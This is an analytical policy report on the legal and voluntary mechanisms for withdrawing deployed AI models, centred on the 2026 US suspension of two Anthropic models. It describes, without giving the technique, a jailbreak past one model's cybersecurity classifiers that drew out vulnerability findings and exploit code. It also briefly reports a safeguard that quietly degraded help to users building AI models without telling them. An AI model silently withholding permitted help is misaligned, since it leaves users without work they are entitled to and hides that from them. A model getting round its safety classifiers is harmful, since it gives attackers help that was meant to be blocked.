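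Makers lose sales when they withdraw a capability, but they may lose more by waiting. Carmakers that delayed recalls, for example, suffered larger stock market losses. Managers may still delay, because the loss from a withdrawal is immediate and certain, while a later scandal may never happen. Regulators may instead ban too much, as Figueroa and colleagues' model suggested. That is a good reason to let makers appeal against orders and to make orders expire.

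The clustering of car recalls gives some support to the idea that companies fear being the first to withdraw a product. O'Brien and colleagues expect the same fear among AI developers, since a company that pulls a model as a precaution may fall behind competitors that care less about safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes an opposing force he calls the "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract staff and customers, and other companies then copy them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

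This evidence is anecdotal and comes from an interested party. It also concerns practices that help a company recruit, whereas a withdrawal takes something away from paying customers. Amodei does not think setting an example is enough either. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes the same essay's warning that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. That argument is strong for catastrophes, which a single unsafe model could cause, but weaker for the dose assistant, whose fault harms only its own users.

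A mandate removes the disadvantage of withdrawing a capability first only if it applies to every company with the same fault. If a jailbreak works on three companies' models and an authority suspends one of them, both customers and attackers will move to the other two.

### The argument for voluntary action

Supporters of voluntary withdrawal argue that developers can act quickly, know the system well and are more willing to report faults when they have less to fear.

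A developer can switch off a hosted feature faster than any authority can investigate and write an order. But most delay comes before the decision to withdraw, as the car recalls showed, so voluntary withdrawal is faster only when the company already wants to act.

A developer can choose a narrow measure because it knows whether a fault lies in the model, a tool or a classifier, and which customers depend on the feature. Officials who don't know this can cause more disruption than they intend. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the export-control order of June 2026 restricted two Anthropic models only for foreign nationals, but everyone lost access because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time.

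A developer can also use its knowledge to impose restrictions that nobody else can see or check. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) describes a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 that weakened the model's help to people building new AI models. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in the model's technical documentation but did not notify affected users when it happened, and many of them accused the company of suppressing competition. Anthropic apologised and made the refusals visible. In November 2026 some users alleged that a later Claude model was again interfering with such work without telling them, although it is unclear whether the behaviour they described was related to its safeguards. A safety restriction that also hampers competitors needs an outside check, even if the company's motives are good.

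The argument about reporting is harder to answer, because staff have a reason to look less closely and write less down if admitting a fault can lead to a forced shutdown. But manufacturers don't report reliably when left to decide for themselves, as GM's handling of its faulty ignition switch showed. The US Federal Aviation Administration compromises by waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations, while keeping its power to ground aircraft. An AI regulator could likewise be lenient about faults that a company reports itself, but keep the power to suspend a model that remains dangerous.

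The maker should usually act first because it is faster and can be more precise, but an authority should be able to act if the maker does not. That power affects the maker's decision even if the authority rarely uses it. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this point about banks, whose supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Outside monitors who could inspect an AI company but not penalize it would have much less influence.

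### Who can order a withdrawal in the European Union

Article 20 of the EU AI Act gives the first duty to act to the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants. A provider with reason to consider that its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities. The duty to correct or withdraw depends on a breach, not directly on a defect or a balance of harms and benefits. However, a dangerous system will often breach the Act anyway, because the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and their makers to manage risks.

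The duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The dose assistant would probably belong to the later group as a medical device, but EU law on medical devices already imposes a very similar duty on its maker.

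National market surveillance authorities have had their powers under Article 79 of the EU AI Act since 2 August 2026. An authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the authority finds a breach, it tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system by a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the company fails to do so, the authority can remove the system from its national market. Other member states must then take similar measures, unless one of them or the Commission objects within three months.

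For now, these authorities can act mainly against practices that the Act bans, such as certain kinds of harmful manipulation, and against breaches of its transparency rules, because most of the rules for high-risk systems have been postponed. Article 82 also covers high-risk systems that are dangerous despite complying with the Act, but it will have no practical effect until the high-risk rules apply.

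The European Commission supervises general-purpose models. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a request is close to an order. Before making one, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of one of the most powerful models voluntarily offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the case without ordering a withdrawal.

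The Omnibus also gives the Commission's AI Office most of the supervision of AI systems whose maker built the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office will therefore usually handle a fault in a large developer's own chatbot, while national authorities will handle a fault in a hiring tool that another firm has built on the same model.

### Who can order a withdrawal in the United States

No US statute gives a federal agency general power to withdraw AI models for safety reasons, but some agencies have powers over particular products. NHTSA can demand a recall of driving software, and the FDA can order one for a medical device. The Federal Trade Commission can sue over unfair or deceptive practices and negotiate restrictions. In a 2023 settlement, for example, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. The export controls of June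 2026 stopped two general-purpose models, but Congress wrote the underlying law to control what leaves the country, and it contains no procedure for judging whether a model is safe.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no official the power to suspend a model.

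New York came closer to mandating withdrawal. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and made the law more like California's. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours but includes no power to order a model withdrawn.

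An attorney general in either state could still ask a court for an injunction under general law, such as consumer protection law. The judge would then have to decide, without a statutory test written for that question, whether a model is too dangerous to use.

### What companies promise about deployed models

With so little law in force, a lot depends on the companies' own policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compares the policies of twelve developers. Nine, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had set conditions for halting deployment plans. A company typically promises not to release a model with a dangerous capability until suitable safeguards are ready. That promise alone does not cover a model whose safeguards fail after release.

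Anthropic had the clearest rule for deployed models. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2025), if a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had, the company would first try interim measures, such as blocking some responses or using a weaker model for the dangerous subject. If those were inadequate, it would "de-deploy" the model and replace it with a less capable one until the original met the required standard. In February 2026, version 3 replaced much of this system of fixed triggers with regular risk reports and public goals. It is doubtful whether the earlier promise still binds the company.

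OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) calls for a new assessment if the company significantly changes how it deploys an existing model, for example by letting customers train it further. This provision doesn't cover a fault discovered when use hasn't changed, and neither does the company's newer Frontier Governance Framework. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, September 2025) provides for post-release reviews of a model's safety case, the documented argument that its risks are acceptable. The company may then update the safeguards, but the framework doesn't specify when it must withdraw the model.

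All three companies have made a firmer commitment by signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories promise to proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, the responses listed in the Code include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model "as necessary". Each company still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Signing is optional, but the Commission takes the Code into account when it judges whether a company complies with the AI Act.

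Anthropic's latest voluntary measures concern models customers do not yet have. Wright reports that in November 2026 the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had caused the delay. These steps may show that the company will accept some delay for safety, but they are weak evidence that it would withdraw a model its customers rely on.

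### The 2026 proposals

During 2026 members of Congress and AI companies put forward several plans for statutory powers.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework (June) | The government | A significant risk of catastrophic harm |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | The Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies, including loss of control |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | The Secretary of Commerce, with a hearing available | An imminent catastrophic risk |
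| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent catastrophic risk from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
| Amodei's principles (November) | The government, through a defined administrative process | An unacceptable risk to the public |

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published eight days after OpenAI's plan, proposed authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a deployment, while Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse one. The power to reverse a deployment matters more for withdrawal, because a power only to block releases cannot remove a model that is already on sale.

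Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer without the means to shut down its models would face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order could face up to $20 million a day. Roll Call reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. The department would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence before ordering emergency action (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

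The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, has the most detailed procedure. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes it as follows:

1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
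2. The Secretary may then issue a provisional order to suspend or restrict the model. The developer first gets notice and a chance to correct the problem, unless the danger is too close. The order expires after 45 days.
3. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
4. Every order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed.
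5. The developer can demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

Licensed outside evaluators would supply some of the evidence. They would have access to unredacted records when assessing the largest developers. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) would require them to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. They would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, much like the balance test for medicines.

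The requirement to state the conditions for return improves on most company policies. The expiry dates are more questionable. They protect developers from an order that officials have forgotten or can no longer defend, but they also allow a model to return unrepaired when the order lapses. A suspended model produces no new incidents, so the fresh finding would have to rest on offline tests or on old evidence that officials had re-examined.

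The bill would also do nothing about the dose assistant, which injures patients one at a time. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on an online forum, observes that developers would have to report some incidents that harmed nobody, yet the government could act only on very large dangers. This gap may encourage honest reporting, because a company that discloses a small incident would not usually risk a shutdown. But it would leave smaller, repeated harms to other laws.

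The two bills would also need reconciling. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, while the AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security act in much the same emergencies.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would make orders harder to obtain. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before suspending a model, and that no other agency or official could suspend one. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model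 would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking it. In the threshold formula's terms, the judge would have to weigh B, but L would count only towards proving that the danger was large enough. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

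In November, Amodei proposed letting the government block both commercial releases and the training or use of frontier models inside companies. Stanton quotes his condition that the government follow a "well-defined administrative process", to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. That is closer to the FRONTIER Act than to the October draft. It is unclear from the quoted wording whether the power would cover a model already in public use.

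None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act was introduced and sent to committee on 23 July. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to regulate AI. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

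### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules, or the regulator, to serve its own interests. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Some supporters of regulation are also suspicious. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called it foolish to say that no rules are needed, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

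Some fear that Anthropic wants rules that would hold back its competitors. Its June framework would exempt companies with no more than $500 million in AI revenue and no more than $1 billion in AI research spending, so small start-ups would not bear the costs of testing. The November proposal to moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry is more open to this criticism. Such a limit could help keep the leading companies ahead, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted in September that Anthropic was leading the race. A power to withdraw dangerous models is unlikely to have that effect, because it would most affect the companies with the most capable deployed models, including Anthropic.

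The October draft gives more support to the opposite fear, that a company which helps write the law will make its own models hard to stop. Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's experience of a capricious government. A company with that experience has good reason to want a judge involved, but the judge could review an order after it takes effect, as happened with phenformin. Under the October draft, an imminently dangerous model could stay in use until the Commerce Department won its case.

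## The US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models three days after their release. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the government had never used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Both models were back within three weeks, after Anthropic changed a safeguard and made several promises. Much of the evidence remains secret, so any judgement of the case has to allow for what officials may have known.

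### From release to return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, which lacked Fable's cybersecurity blocks, to selected cyberdefenders. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The scheme was expressly voluntary and created no licensing requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). CEPA, a think tank, notes that US and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its launch.

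On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon had also told Anthropic, and that Jassy first raised the issue on a White House call about something else. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning. On Friday, officials pressed Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the models. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm, cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes.

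The order arrived at 5:21 pm in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign staff, access to either model. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so by about 10 pm it had cut off access to both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

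Anthropic's engineers met Commerce Department officials the following Monday. On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, many of them abroad.

### The jailbreak and the weaker models

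The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities, something its classifiers should have prevented. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. Anthropic did not mention the exploit code until 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

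Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It gave the same tasks to less capable models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day, and that the government's response seemed far out of line with the findings.

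This argument concerns L in the threshold formula, the loss from leaving a faulty capability in use. An attacker who can get the same help from Kimi K2.7 loses nothing when Fable 5 is withdrawn, so L should include only the harm that Fable 5 adds. If it adds almost none, no probability of misuse is high enough to justify a suspension.

The tests don't fully support that conclusion. They show that the researchers' results did not require Fable 5, but not that the same technique would fail on harder targets that weaker models can't handle. Anthropic says its classifiers deliberately block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and that the technique got only these harmless requests through. That is plausible, but the company published no trial of the technique on tasks that only a model as strong as Mythos can do. It also did not say how many attempts or hints the weaker models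 needed.

If every developer argues this way, each can point to the others' models as proof that its own adds little, and none has to withdraw anything, however dangerous the models become collectively. The argument is strongest when the alternative is a model the government can't restrict, such as a Chinese one.

An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set. On this view, the danger was what a model could do without its safeguards, and the report mattered because it suggested that the safeguards could fail.

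### The government's reasons

Trump's adviser David Sacks gave the fullest public account of the government's case. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak and that Amodei refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly". He considered any bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon serious.

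In his letter, Lutnick warned of a different danger, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no evidence for this risk and, as News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) notes, did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

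The fear of foreign use, unlike the jailbreak, explains why the order covered Mythos 5. That model had no cybersecurity blocks, so a way around Fable 5's blocks did not make Mythos 5 more dangerous. Officials already had doubts about who was using Anthropic's strongest models. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on The Washington Post, report that the government had approved 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

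A third complaint was about Anthropic's conduct. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the warning. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access. Anthropic's side says nobody told the company what the threat was. In both accounts, Anthropic kept Fable 5 running on Friday afternoon, but they differ on how much officials had shown the company by then.

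An actual attack would have been the strongest evidence for the order. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Nolan notes that the basis for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak.

At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, denied that the order had been a reaction to a phone call. He said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026) and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did such assessments. The government has not published that evaluation or any evidence of Chinese use. Outsiders know the Amazon report only from descriptions by people who have read it, and the text of the order became public only because Bloomberg obtained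 it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the jailbreak was the officials' only evidence or part of a much stronger case.

### What brought the models back

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the reported technique, and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company also says that when the classifier fails to block the technique, the answers are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

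That last claim matters because attackers can try again. If the classifier had an independent 99% chance of stopping each attempt, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to spot and stop people who keep trying. Even so, the percentage alone is a poor measure of safety. It also covers only the technique in the report, and attackers can look for others.

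CAISI tested the safeguards, giving the repair a check from outside Anthropic. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new versions and agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that verdict also covered the old version, the government's own experts thought highly of safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate. Both judgments could be right, since a strong system can still have one hole. But CAISI's results are known only through Anthropic's summary, so it is impossible to tell how much the new classifier improved the safeguards.

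The repair also made Fable 5 less useful. The new classifier more often flags ordinary coding and debugging as an attack, so programmers get the fallback model's answer to some harmless requests. Anthropic promised to reduce these errors but gave no figure for them.

Several other conditions and promises accompanied the return, and most had little to do with the fault:

| Condition or promise | Bearing on the reported jailbreak |
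|---|---|
| A new classifier | Blocks the technique |
| Tests by CAISI | Check the repair |
| Looking for security risks, and telling the government about new jailbreaks and malicious activity | Could speed up the response to the next one |
| A list of approved users for Mythos 5 | None, though it limits who can use a model without cybersecurity blocks |
| Early government access to future models | None |
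| Computing capacity and staff for joint research | None |
| Work on a common industry standard | None |

It is unclear which of these the government insisted on. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes Lutnick's letter of 30 June as mentioning three commitments: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list was longer and included work it had begun before the order. The letter that partly restored Mythos 5 was even vaguer. Lutnick found "appropriate safeguards" in place, but *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that it was not clear how Anthropic had met the government's concerns.

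The wider promises can be defended. If officials thought Anthropic had brushed off a warning, a duty to report the next one addressed that concern. Early access to future models could also catch a weakness before anyone relies on the product. But an authority that can ask for anything in exchange for lifting a suspension has an extra reason to impose one. Lutnick also reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, so a safe model could go offline because its maker had broken a promise about something else. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, adds that the letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and offered no hearing or appeal.

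### Whether the evidence was sufficient

Officials had good reasons to take the warning seriously. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release, which implied that the possible loss was very large. The threshold formula suggests that any credible evidence may be enough to justify action against harms on that scale. Amazon was a credible source because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money if it raised a false alarm. Nobody could be sure on Friday afternoon how many of Fable 5's abilities the technique would expose, and if it exposed all of them, an attacker might need only the weekend to do serious damage.

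The discovery of a jailbreak was weak evidence of a serious fault, because people find minor jailbreaks in every model. Suppose officials had put the chance of a dangerous hole in the safeguards at 2%, and that outsiders find a minor jailbreak in the first week 99% of the time if there is such a hole and 90% of the time if there isn't. Finding one would then raise the probability only to 2.2%. Anthropic had predicted such findings at launch, and it protested that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* likewise objects that all software has flaws that need patching, and that a government could use any of them to justify a shutdown.

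The calculation holds only if officials knew that the jailbreak was minor. On Friday they had a report of uncertain severity, which deserved more weight than a jailbreak known to be minor. But they could have resolved much of the uncertainty within days. Anthropic had compared the results with what GPT-5.5 could do by that evening, and government testers could have repeated the comparison and tried the technique on harder tasks.

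A suspension of a few days was defensible on the public evidence, because wrongly leaving access in place might have caused irreversible harm. The case for keeping Fable 5 suspended for eighteen days is much weaker. It depends either on what the later tests found or on the unpublished evidence about China, and the government has explained neither.

### Whether the measure was proportionate

The government asked Anthropic to cooperate before imposing the controls, which officials described as a last resort after hours of requests. But Anthropic could not have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so it could comply in time only by switching the model off.

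The best argument for a complete shutdown is that the milder options relied on the classifiers, which the researchers had just got past. To send all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, for example, Anthropic would have needed a classifier to recognise them. Customers also had a good fallback, because every older Claude model was still running.

Anthropic could have avoided that weakness by restricting Fable 5 to verified organisations, much as Lutnick did with Mythos 5 two weeks later. The phenformin order exempted patients who could not do without the drug, but the approved defenders who used Mythos 5 had no exemption until 26 June, although the jailbreak did not affect their model. Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the government to lift the order,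 arguing that it could help adversaries more than it hurt them.

The order was also uneven because it applied only to Anthropic, while rival models that could produce the same results stayed on sale. Anthropic was then suing the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, but Sacks denied that it had any connection with the dispute. Concern about Mythos-level ability would give the government a reason to single out the only company whose released models had reached that level, but it would not explain a ban on every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries.

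William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, is more sympathetic to officials. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, Reinsch argues that officials always risk controlling a technology too little, which arms adversaries, or too much, which deprives US companies of revenue and encourages other countries to build alternatives. Reinsch also doubts that any technical fix is permanent. That is a good reason not to trust the new classifier too much, but it applies equally to the models the government did not restrict.

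The order was broader than the known danger required. Restricting access to verified customers would have removed most of the risk from anonymous attackers and let defenders keep working.

### Export controls as a recall power

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports, effective immediately. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. This one cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries including China and Russia.

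The first legal difficulty is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department concluded that remote access to software is not an export. Users of Fable 5 receive its answers but not its weights. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already applied. The second difficulty is that the rule on military intelligence covers specific countries, while the order applied to everyone without US citizenship or permanent residence.

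Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for making or using controlled items, which might cover instructions for a cyberattack. The department could also argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own systems on its answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* offers a counterexample. People can reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet showing that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export.

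No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

Even if the order was lawful, export control is a poor tool for a safety recall because it regulates who receives a product, not whether it is safe. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak without breaching the order. The order worked as a recall only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality; otherwise, Fable 5 would have stayed on for US users with the fault unrepaired. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom may have been needed for the repair.

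The procedure also had fewer requirements than those for medicines and cars. Kessler told Congress that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not need approval from other departments, and none had been sought. Lutnick set no time limit and no test for the models' return. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks" when he lifted the order. He did not explain how a better classifier had reduced them.

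The best defence of using an export-control order is that the government had no better tool, and officials who believed they faced an emergency could not be expected to wait for Congress to create one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) suggests that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may be limited to private orders of this kind. Mayer Brown points to a middle course in which the department would publish the technical features that make a model subject to control, so that every developer knows which models are covered.

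Anthropic's June framework shows that it wanted the government to have some power of this kind. Two days before the order, Amodei had also called for mandatory testing by outside experts (Hendrix, 2026, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). The company objected that this order came without a transparent process or technical findings.

### The cost to users and what changed afterwards

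Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people were affected. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had been using Fable 5. But Fable 5, like Tay and Galactica, had been available too briefly for many customers to depend on it.

The order may do lasting damage to confidence in US AI. French politicians cited the shutdown as proof that a country relying on foreign AI can lose it overnight, although Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, warned against reading it as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe. In an August letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), five US senators wrote that customers who cannot predict such orders will turn to Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, but did not show that the suspension caused the rise. Spencer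 Fane advises customers to rewrite their contracts, because an eighteen-day shutdown is too long for the usual outage credits and may be too short to justify ending the agreement.

Practice has changed more than formal procedure. Anthropic now monitors jailbreak reports around the clock and is drafting a scale for rating their severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners, at the government's request. Review under the June executive order remains voluntary, but the threat of government action makes it close to compulsory. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they stay away.

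The senators asked the administration for the criteria it uses to impose and lift restrictions, a way for companies to contest the evidence, and equal treatment of models with similar abilities. They accepted that the security concern may have been real. In September Lutnick told Axios (*Lutnick*, 2026) that the administration now trusted Anthropic because "They've done what we asked." He was judging the company's cooperation, so other developers could not learn from his answer how safe a suspended model must be before it can return.

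## How withdrawn medicines and suspended driverless cars returned

A withdrawn product may be fit to return if at least one of four things has changed: the evidence about its danger, the product itself, who uses it, or how closely its maker watches for harm. A carmaker can usually change the car, but a drugmaker cannot change a medicine's molecule, so a medicine's return depends on the other three.

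When hardly anyone is taking a medicine, a lack of new reports of harm doesn't show that it is safe. Before it can return, someone has to find new evidence or decide that its benefits outweigh its known risk for certain patients.

### Natalizumab

Natalizumab (brand name Tysabri) treats multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord. The drug keeps immune cells out of the brain, which prevents many relapses but weakens the brain's protection against infection. The FDA approved it in November 2004. In February 2005 its manufacturer, Biogen Idec, withdrew it because three patients in clinical trials had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a viral brain infection that usually causes death or severe disability. Two of the three died (Kawamoto, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2012, *Anti-Integrin Therapy for Multiple Sclerosis*).

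PML can look like a relapse of multiple sclerosis, so doctors might have missed other cases. Researchers therefore invited patients who had received the drug in trials to be examined. The 3,116 who took part gave a medical history and had a physical examination and a brain scan. Researchers also tested some patients' spinal fluid for the JC virus, which causes PML. NIH's *Evaluation of Patients Treated With Natalizumab Finds No New Cases* (2006) reports that an independent committee reviewed 44 patients with suspicious findings and found no new cases. The risk was therefore about 1 in 1,000 for patients who had taken the drug for an average of 17.9 months.

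Three cases are too few to estimate the risk precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000. But the examinations made it very unlikely that many cases had gone undiagnosed, which had been the most alarming possibility. Suspensions usually cut off evidence, but the researchers could still gather it by studying people who had already taken the drug.

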